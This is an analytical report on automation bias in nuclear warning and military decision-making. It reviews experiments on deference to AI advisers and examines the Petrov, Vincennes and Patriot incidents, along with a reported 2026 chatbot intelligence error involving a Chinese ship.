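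Officials' caution supports his view. At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, participants with government experience said people were unwilling to take risks with nuclear command, and that much of its equipment was too old to run modern AI. Others thought senior leaders were often keener on AI than the people below them. Participants knew of no American guidance for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command and control.

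Singer is probably right about the decision to launch, but his argument covers less of the warning process. A president can keep full authority over nuclear weapons and still depend on software that has filtered the tracks, scored the alerts or summarised the intelligence. American officials have described some of these uses only as possibilities. In *The Guardian's Edge*, which Edwards (2026) dates to March 2026 in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, Space Systems Command lists an application that could help a warning unit identify the type of missile it is tracking. It also describes a general-purpose AI platform that the Pentagon has made available across the department. Staff who prepare nuclear briefings might use that platform for routine writing, but this is an inference that no official has confirmed.

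## How far people defer to machines in experiments

A leader who keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons can refuse to act on a false alarm, but only if the leader or an adviser suspects it is false. For decades, psychologists have studied how well people notice the mistakes of automated systems, mostly in aviation and medicine. Two recent experiments used a military task, and a third put people in a simulated nuclear crisis.

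### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a standard definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning they take the machine's answer instead of looking at the evidence. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as a warning officer would by reporting an attack because software had labelled a research rocket as a missile. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not report it, such as a real missile that the software had filtered out.

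*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error in people using software that checks prescriptions. Between 52 and 66 per cent of participants acted on a false alert, depending on the condition. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, omission errors were between a quarter and a third more common than without software. Correct alerts greatly reduced mistakes. *Automation bias*, a review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that focused on healthcare, found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. If doctors would otherwise err in 20 cases out of 100, they would err in about 25 with wrong advice.

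Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be trusted. In missile warning, it could lead officers to dismiss a true report of an attack. The same people can make both errors. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a simulated face recognition system that was more than 90 per cent accurate. This made participants more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on faces that people usually find easy to match, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

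People can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose an officer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, a program does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the program is right in about 83 per cent of cases. An officer with no other information should therefore side with the program, and will be wrong in the other 17 per cent. Bias is easier to identify when participants can check the answer themselves.

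### Why people check reliable machines less

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies of tasks that participants could also have done by hand. They found automation bias even in people with a single task, usually a diagnosis, when the machine's answer was hard to check. The prevailing view had been that the bias arises only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera linked it to mental load in general. Their evidence was patchy, because the studies reported bias in different ways and few tested its statistical significance against a control group.

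*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes the review's conclusion that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking takes effort, and people who repeatedly check a machine without finding a mistake have little reason to continue. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A missile-warning crew could face all three conditions.

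Automation bias can increase while total errors fall. If a machine errs once in 100 cases and its operator catches 80 per cent of the errors, one case in 500 goes wrong. If a better machine errs once in 10,000 cases and the operator catches only 10 per cent, about one in 11,000 goes wrong. The second arrangement is much safer, even though the operator is a much weaker safeguard. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, and that automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

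This calculation is reassuring only if the machine is about equally reliable in all its answers. In missile warning, nuclear attacks are so rare that a report of one is far less likely to be correct than the classification of an everyday track. A crew that had learned to trust the program on ordinary launches would then extend that trust to attack reports, which are its least reliable answers.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

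*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Respondents used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents judged ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right and did not tell respondents.

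Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with respondents' scores on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 per cent at the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attributed this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people who knew nothing about AI distrusted it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more were aware of its limits.

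The curve is weaker evidence of overreliance than this account suggests, because it includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, so the estimate for the highest scores depends on few people. In the practice rounds, respondents correctly identified an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

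Respondents changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a person. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that people may think even an unfinished algorithm is better than an untrained analyst.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a little extra credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

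The paper reports several measures of how often the two groups changed their answers and how often they followed or rejected the AI's advice.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, share of all rounds with advice (descriptive tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answer, overall rate in the paper's text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Same measure, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Same measure, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
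| Same measure, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Same measure, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for easier rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The switching rates in the paper's text are about half those in its descriptive tables, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

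Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The figures of 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for cadets are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates cover only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice results, and knowledge and views of AI. They are about twice as high, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (15 to 21 per cent for the public and 4 to 12 per cent for cadets).

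The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues concluded that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. They wrote that they had selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But the analysis includes 1,592 rounds, and there were only about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice (702 people had five easier rounds each, and the AI gave advice in 45 per cent of rounds). The analysis therefore seems to cover all of them, including those in which the AI agreed with the respondent. If so, people who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice. This would exaggerate algorithm aversion, especially among the cadets, who had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice.

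The cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be, but hardly at all to whether it was an AI or a person. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues saw this as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more of it. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the label was unrelated to accuracy. If trained officers give more weight to such labels, an unjustified "high confidence" on a warning screen could mislead them more than it would an untrained person.

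The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to bias, but the experiment could not test this. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They were also much better at the task than the public, who identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice results, but the cadets may also have paid more attention.

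Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted which respondents followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that learning about AI protects people from that mistake, although the analysis covered 870 rounds and may have been too small to detect a modest effect. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because respondents could change their answer only after receiving advice. A missile-warning crew would make an omission error if it failed to notice a real attack that the software had not reported.

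### A simulated North Korean launch

*AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's Effective Altruism Forum summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they saw 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications, and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

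One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but that Tao had written or altered. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was roughly right all four times for one of the AI groups, and made one obvious mistake for the other, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

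In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI gave a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

The AI had no secret information, since the stated basis for its assessment was the same 25 indicators that participants saw. Participants who followed it gave its interpretation more weight than evidence they could read for themselves. Still, more than two-thirds of those with the reliable AI refused to launch.

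The result depends on very few people. The percentages are consistent with three launches among 34 people without AI, 11 among 35 with the reliable AI and four among 44 with the AI that had erred. The difference between the first two groups is about 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 41 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly well supported but its size is uncertain.

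Tao acknowledged several other weaknesses. The participants' average age was 27, most reported no relevant expertise, and only 9 per cent had military ties. The result came from a single test crisis. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants might have deferred to any confident adviser. The AI gave a probability and a recommendation together, so the experiment cannot show which changed people's decisions.

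The scenario also differs from launch on warning. North Korea had not fired anything when participants decided whether to attack, so the AI's task was closer to predicting a war than to detecting a missile.

Researchers have also used experiments to study other questions about nuclear automation. One team, writing in War on the Rocks, described surveying British members of parliament and the public about automated nuclear threats. The team tested how people respond to an enemy who hands the launch decision to a computer, not whether they would follow a computer's advice.

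### What training and design can change

In Tao's experiment, seeing the AI fail once brought the launch rate back to about the level of the group without AI. This result makes training crews with deliberate failures worth testing, and such training would be cheap. But the fifth crisis was harmless, so ignoring the AI was the right choice, and the experiment does not show whether participants had learned to check its advice or to disregard it. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people distrust a system after it has failed, even if it is usually very reliable. A crew trained on failures might therefore dismiss a true warning, so a test should include crises in which the AI is right.

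Telling people about a system's errors can also help when the system has not failed dramatically. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a system for detecting mines. When the system raised many false alarms, participants who did not know its false-alarm rate became more willing to report mines themselves, although mines were no more common. Participants who knew the rate hardly changed their behaviour. NORAD could likewise tell its crews how often its own systems raise false alarms.

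*Check the box!* tested two kinds of instruction on 93 people who were choosing job candidates with an AI system. Those warned that the system made errors clicked on one set of detailed pages an average of 22 times, compared with 12 for the control group, although they spent less time on another set. Reminding participants that they were responsible for the decision had little effect on how much they checked, although an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues had listed emphasizing accountability among the measures that can reduce bias. A general reminder that the officer makes the final decision is probably weaker protection than specific information about how the system fails.

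The evidence on showing people the machine's confidence is also mixed. Goddard and colleagues listed regularly updated confidence levels as helpful. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people managing uncrewed vehicles used advice more accurately when shown how the system had reached it, but not when shown the system's confidence. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people performed about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice, and far below the statistical ideal with both. Some earlier experiments found a benefit from graded alarms, possibly because participants had a second task and less time to check. Warning crews also have several tasks, so the laboratory results do not rule out a benefit for them.

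According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make people engage with the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing the data behind a score may therefore be more useful than giving a fluent paragraph that justifies it. In the hiring experiment, according to BrainFacts, people did better when they saw candidates rated on several factors than when they saw only an overall score.

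None of these measures removes the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concluded that attempts to make people check automated advice had so far achieved little. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also found that organisations' policies can reduce the bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

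### From experiments to a nuclear warning

Nobody can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear decision in a laboratory. Horowitz and Kahn note research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more important. Tao adds that leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, and that people in real danger would make more effort to think for themselves. But stress, complexity and lack of time make careful checking harder. An imaginary strike has no real consequences, so the share of participants who launched is weak evidence of how often a president would. The difference between the groups is more informative, because every group faced the same imaginary stakes.

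The experiments also had far more errors than a working system would. About half the advice on aircraft was wrong, whereas a warning crew might see correct results for months. If constant accuracy makes people check less, experiments lasting a few minutes may understate the bias of an experienced operator. They are less likely to understate it for a president, who has seldom seen the system work and so has had little chance to get used to trusting it.

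Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by pointing out that relatively junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft, so their results apply better to a warning crew than to a president. Research has not settled whether experience makes operators less prone to bias. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on medical safety, describes conflicting evidence. A president would usually hear the machine's assessment from an officer. Since the public in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment deferred most to a well-tested human, an officer who confidently repeated a program's mistake might persuade a president more than the program itself would.

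All three experiments tested people alone, while American officers assess warnings in conferences. A group is more likely to include someone who doubts the machine, and officers at different command posts can compare data. But if every post displays the output of the same program, the officers' agreement adds no independent evidence. Junior officers may also hesitate to contradict a general. Kahn and colleagues suggested laboratory experiments with teams. They also warned that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, so even officers without automation bias would act on its errors.

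Feedback is the hardest experimental condition to reproduce for warning crews. Tao's participants learned after each of the first four crises whether the AI had been right, and that experience determined how much they trusted it in the fifth. Crews get no such feedback on nuclear attacks, and exercises can only give them outcomes scripted in advance. If the program is always right in those exercises, officers may learn to defer to it.

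## Four cases in which people overruled or obeyed the machine

Military crews can lose a ship and must answer to superiors, unlike participants in an experiment. Official inquiries sometimes record what was on the crews' screens and why they acted as they did. In 1983 a Soviet officer rightly rejected a computer warning of an American missile attack. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In 2003 American missile crews accepted incorrect computer classifications and shot down a British aircraft and an American one. In the spring of 2026, according to CNN, American forces were about to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error when officials checked the intelligence.

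Only the 1983 case concerned nuclear warning. All four are cases in which something went wrong, because nobody holds an inquiry when a machine is right and people follow it. The cases therefore cannot show how often people should trust machines, but they show what helped people notice a mistake and what kept them from noticing one.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. Oko, a new Soviet satellite system, reported that the United States had launched a land-based missile. Four more reports followed. Petrov's centre checked satellite warnings before they went to the main early warning command centre. The alarm was false, and it came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and the KGB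 was looking for signs of an American attack under the RYAN programme.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the satellite had probably detected. Nine Oko satellites took turns watching the American missile fields from long elliptical orbits. That night Cosmos 1382 was watching from near its highest point, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there the missile fields lay at the very edge of the Earth's disc. The designers had chosen this shallow angle so that a missile would stand out once it had climbed above most of the air. Sunlight reflected from near the ground had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared.

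High clouds spoiled this arrangement because they also lie above much of the absorbing air. Close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, the missile fields and the sun came into line. When the alarm went off, a straight line from Cosmos 1382 to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, continued into space, would have met the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but at such an angle they can reflect it like a mirror. The system reported a series of launches as successive clouds caught the light.

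Forden and colleagues called the cloud explanation a guess, but later Soviet behaviour supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite fixed over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. Two satellites then viewed the missile fields from very different angles, so at least one would always be free of the glare. American satellites face the same difficulty. Arms Control Wonk (2008) reproduces a 2006 image from one of them in which even low clouds are very bright.

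Petrov explained his decision in several interviews, including one with the journalist David Hoffman that *The Washington Post* published in 1999. He told Hoffman that he had a funny feeling in his gut. He also believed that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new and already had a doubtful record. After several minutes, ground radars had also found nothing to confirm the launches.

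The missing radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they had risen above the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact. For roughly the first half of the flight, the radars would have detected nothing in a real attack either. Petrov had to judge the alarm before the radars could show whether it was real, and the absence of warheads on radar confirmed his judgment only later.

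His argument about the number of missiles was stronger. He judged that a real attack was very unlikely to produce an alarm showing so few missiles. But the argument worked only because the fault produced a small number. NORAD's screens had shown about 1,400 missiles in November 1979, and an officer who relied on numbers alone would have believed the warning. The argument would also have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles aimed at command posts.

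Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war depends on what other people would have done. He was convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. He told BBC News that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night", according to a press article held by the National Security Archive. Blair thought the whole Soviet system was primed to expect an attack and retaliate quickly, and he called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of counter-intelligence in the KGB's foreign service, said that the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, deeply distrusted American leaders and might have been tempted to strike first.

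But Petrov could not order a launch. His report would have passed through the main warning centre and the General Staff before it reached Andropov. Forden and colleagues think the alerts may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. In that case he was advising people who already knew of the alarm. According to Podvig, the integrated launch-on-warning system that Soviet planners conceived in about 1972 was to include radars as well as satellites, which suggests that they meant the radars to check satellite alarms. The radars would have found no warheads, so to launch in response to this alarm, Soviet leaders would have had to act before the radars could check it or in spite of the result.

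Nobody can rule that out for the autumn of 1983, but the evidence does not establish the popular claim that one man's judgment alone prevented a nuclear war. Petrov did keep a false confirmation from reaching his superiors, who would have had even less chance than he did to find the fault.

General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence units, said Petrov had acted correctly. Petrov recalled that Votintsev promised him a reward, but that he instead received a reprimand for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He believed the investigators wanted to blame human error because otherwise they would have had to admit that the Soviet Union had rushed a faulty system into service.

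### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once. Its recordings show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it, but the crew thought the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

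The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports a more complicated account than the crew simply rejecting correct data from a machine. The *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The airliner was inside its assigned air corridor, but it was flying towards the ship and had left 27 minutes later than any scheduled departure. Standing orders also required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

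The crew's belief that Flight 655 was an F-14 came from a signal picked up by a radio receiver. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio signal, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The main Aegis system received only one code from Flight 655, in a mode that airliners use. But the ship's identification supervisor also had a separate IFF receiver, and he had to set the distance it covered by hand. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The receiver briefly picked up a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from another aircraft, perhaps one on the ground at the airport. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on one of the large screens.

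This mistake was closer to automation bias than to distrust of machines. The receiver had detected a real signal, but the crew attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The resulting label was only one man's interpretation, yet it appeared on the screen alongside radar measurements.

The mistake about altitude had a different cause. The large screens could not show altitude, which appeared only in a small readout on each operator's console. In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer who coordinated information about aircraft repeatedly called out that the plane was descending. His own readout would have shown it climbing. The ship's senior air-defence officer, who sat beside the captain, passed the report on as fact without checking the readout in front of him. He told the inquiry that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who reported it. The captain, Will Rogers, was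 watching the boats and relied on the officer's report.

Medical experts advising the inquiry suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to a story they already believe. Three other crew members supported his version, but it is unclear whether they reached it independently.

A change of track number may also have played a part. Aegis first labelled Flight 655 as track 4474. When the *Vincennes* exchanged data with a nearby American frigate, USS *Sides*, it adopted that ship's number for the airliner, 4131. About three minutes later a British warship transmitted the old number for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, which was flying at 448 knots. Two men on the *Vincennes* later remembered Flight 655 flying at about 445 or 450 knots, although its true speed was about 380. Anyone who called up the old number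 would have seen data for the wrong aircraft. The recordings show a different operator doing so for five seconds, but there is no record of what the captain and his two senior officers called up on their consoles, so this explanation is unproven.

Some people did suspect that the plane was a civilian aircraft. One officer on the *Vincennes* jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand. Two sailors on the *Sides* thought the plane was carrying pilgrims and said they had told their superior, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged that the aircraft was no threat to his own ship, noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere.

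Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers had known of the aircraft for about four of those minutes, and he made his final decision in less than a minute. He had asked for permission to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, but held back because the crew had detected no fighter radar. The plane did not answer repeated radio warnings, and he fired when it was about nine miles away.

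The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone had decided the matter, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe was not a detached judge, because soon after the incident he had told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Still, his argument explains why Rogers might have fired anyway, because Rogers regarded the aircraft as hostile until proven otherwise, and a correct altitude would not have proved it harmless.

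There is little evidence of algorithm aversion here. Nobody told the inquiry that he had read the correct altitude and decided the computer was wrong. Crew members acted on a colleague's spoken report without checking the displayed altitude. The radar data were accurate, but the display made them easy to overlook. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the inquiry blamed the operators and cleared Aegis, which separates human error from the system's design too sharply. Crowe himself recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the assessment of the situation just before the captain had to decide.

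The Pentagon concluded that the crew had made mistakes but had acted reasonably under pressure, and it ordered Crist's command to withdraw an administrative censure.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, two U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery uses a radar and computers to track objects in the air and fires interceptor missiles at those that seem hostile. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers classify the objects and display the results to the crew as icons on a screen. In the first incident, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In the second, it classified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crews did not reject these classifications, and three airmen died.

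The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified, but it published a short summary. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. At least eight of those engagements succeeded. Over the same 30 days, American and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board noted that the 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

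These figures show the effect of the base rate in a working weapon. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which would be excellent in most tests of a classifier. But there were only nine real targets, so two of the 11 engagements by American Patriots, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Patriot was also meant to defend against missiles, not aircraft, and its crews were allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles only in self-defence. A wrong label was therefore enough to make an aircraft they should have left alone appear to be a target they were there to destroy.

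The crews had little independent information. Friendly aircraft should have identified themselves by IFF, but the board found that this had worked very poorly. The problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Data from other radars and aircraft often did not reach the batteries either. The board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

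*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the errors further back. John Hawley, an Army researcher, had led a study of why the crews trusted the system so much. He found that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Its developers did not fully correct these faults in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover them. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, its users had also adopted a culture of "trusting the system without question".

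Training reinforced this trust. Army investigators criticised it for emphasising routine drills over judgment, and Hawley added that commanders tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened.

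Hawley called the crews' reliance on the system automation bias. The label fits their training but is harder to apply to the moment of firing, because a crew that sees a missile on the screen, receives no friendly signal and has no other data has some reason to accept the classification. The Defense Science Board listed the failure of IFF first among the causes and acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. Hawley was trying to explain how the Army had made such errors likely, not to reconstruct each operator's actions. The two accounts are compatible, since the crews had too little information to check the classifications easily and were less likely to try because they were poorly trained.

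The board's summary does not give the time the crews had, but it must have seemed very short, since they believed a missile was approaching. The board accepted that Patriot needed a largely automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, but found it badly suited to a war with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes a further recommendation that crews should practise with confusing situations and surprises. More human control could be a drawback in a large missile attack, when every check would delay the defence.

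Under Hawley's definition, soldiers have effective control of such a system only if they make the decisions themselves rather than uncritically accept its recommendations. By that standard, a person can be formally in the loop and still add almost no protection.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September. An intelligence report that circulated across the U.S. military stated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

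Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more detail from CNN's reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

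Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had made a mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

The story relies on unnamed sources, four of whom told CNN how far the preparations had gone. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The many other articles about the incident repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it. Ynetnews reported that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not reply to CNN. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* said its own request for comment was still unanswered, and the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US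 and China* reported that neither body had issued a statement. There is no clear public sign of an official response since then.

Even if every detail is correct, the incident involved an analyst interpreting documents and a plan to board a ship, not missile warning. China might have retaliated, but "almost started a war" is one source's judgment about what would have followed. The case is relevant because people could make the same kind of error when preparing intelligence that leaders use to interpret an alarm. NORAD once counted such intelligence alongside its satellites and radars, so a false report of enemy preparations could make a later false alarm more believable.

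The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first. A chatbot's answer that would look unchecked on an analyst's screen looks as if professionals have already checked it when it appears in the format of an official report. Officers who received the report apparently had no reason to suspect how the analyst had produced it. The chatbot had also combined two kinds of source into one conclusion, so a reader could not easily tell how much each kind supported the claim about the cargo.

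The most useful fact missing from the public accounts is why officials looked at the report again. They may have been doing a routine check before a risky operation, or someone may have found the claim odd. A routine check would be much more reassuring than a lucky suspicion, because it would probably happen again.

### What made doubt possible

The table compares the conditions under which people could have noticed each error.

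| | Petrov, 1983 | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's output | Wrong: five missiles | Correct altitude, but a separate receiver suggested an F-14 | Wrong: aircraft classified as missiles | Wrong: nuclear components on board |
| What people did | Rejected it | Acted on a false spoken report | Accepted it | Accepted it, then checked |
| Independent evidence | Radar, after about 15 minutes | Other consoles and another ship | IFF, which worked poorly | The original intelligence on the cargo |
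| Knowledge of faults | Petrov distrusted the new system | The crew missed the receiver's wrong setting | Tests had revealed faults, but training left them out | Readers apparently did not know about the chatbot |
| Time | Minutes | Less than one minute for the final decision | Not published, probably very short | Not published, but long enough for aircraft to take off |
| Permission to disagree | Checking alarms was Petrov's job | One officer voiced doubt, but nobody had to resolve it | The culture discouraged questions | Officials could stop the operation |

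Independent evidence helps only if it reaches the person who decides. The Patriot crews lacked it because of technical failures that the Army could have repaired. On the *Vincennes*, several consoles showed it, but the captain heard only a summary. A president would be in a similar position, since an officer would describe the warning in about a minute. This is a reason to include disagreements between sensors in that briefing, even if they make it longer.

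Petrov is the only one of the four known to have doubted the system because of its record. Someone in the Army had similar knowledge of Patriot's record, but the crews did not. Telling operators how their equipment has failed takes little effort, and the mine detection experiment suggests that it can help. General distrust would be less useful, because a Patriot crew that ignored every missile classification might have spared the two aircraft but let an Iraqi missile through.

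Extra time makes a check possible but does not ensure that anyone carries it out. Rogers had under a minute for his final decision, but the officer beside him needed only a second or two to read the altitude. The American forces in 2026 presumably had far longer, yet aircraft had taken off before anyone found the mistake. Waiting could also have given Petrov evidence, because each minute after the fifteenth without a radar detection would have made an attack less likely. A leader who must decide before the radars can detect anything does not get that evidence.

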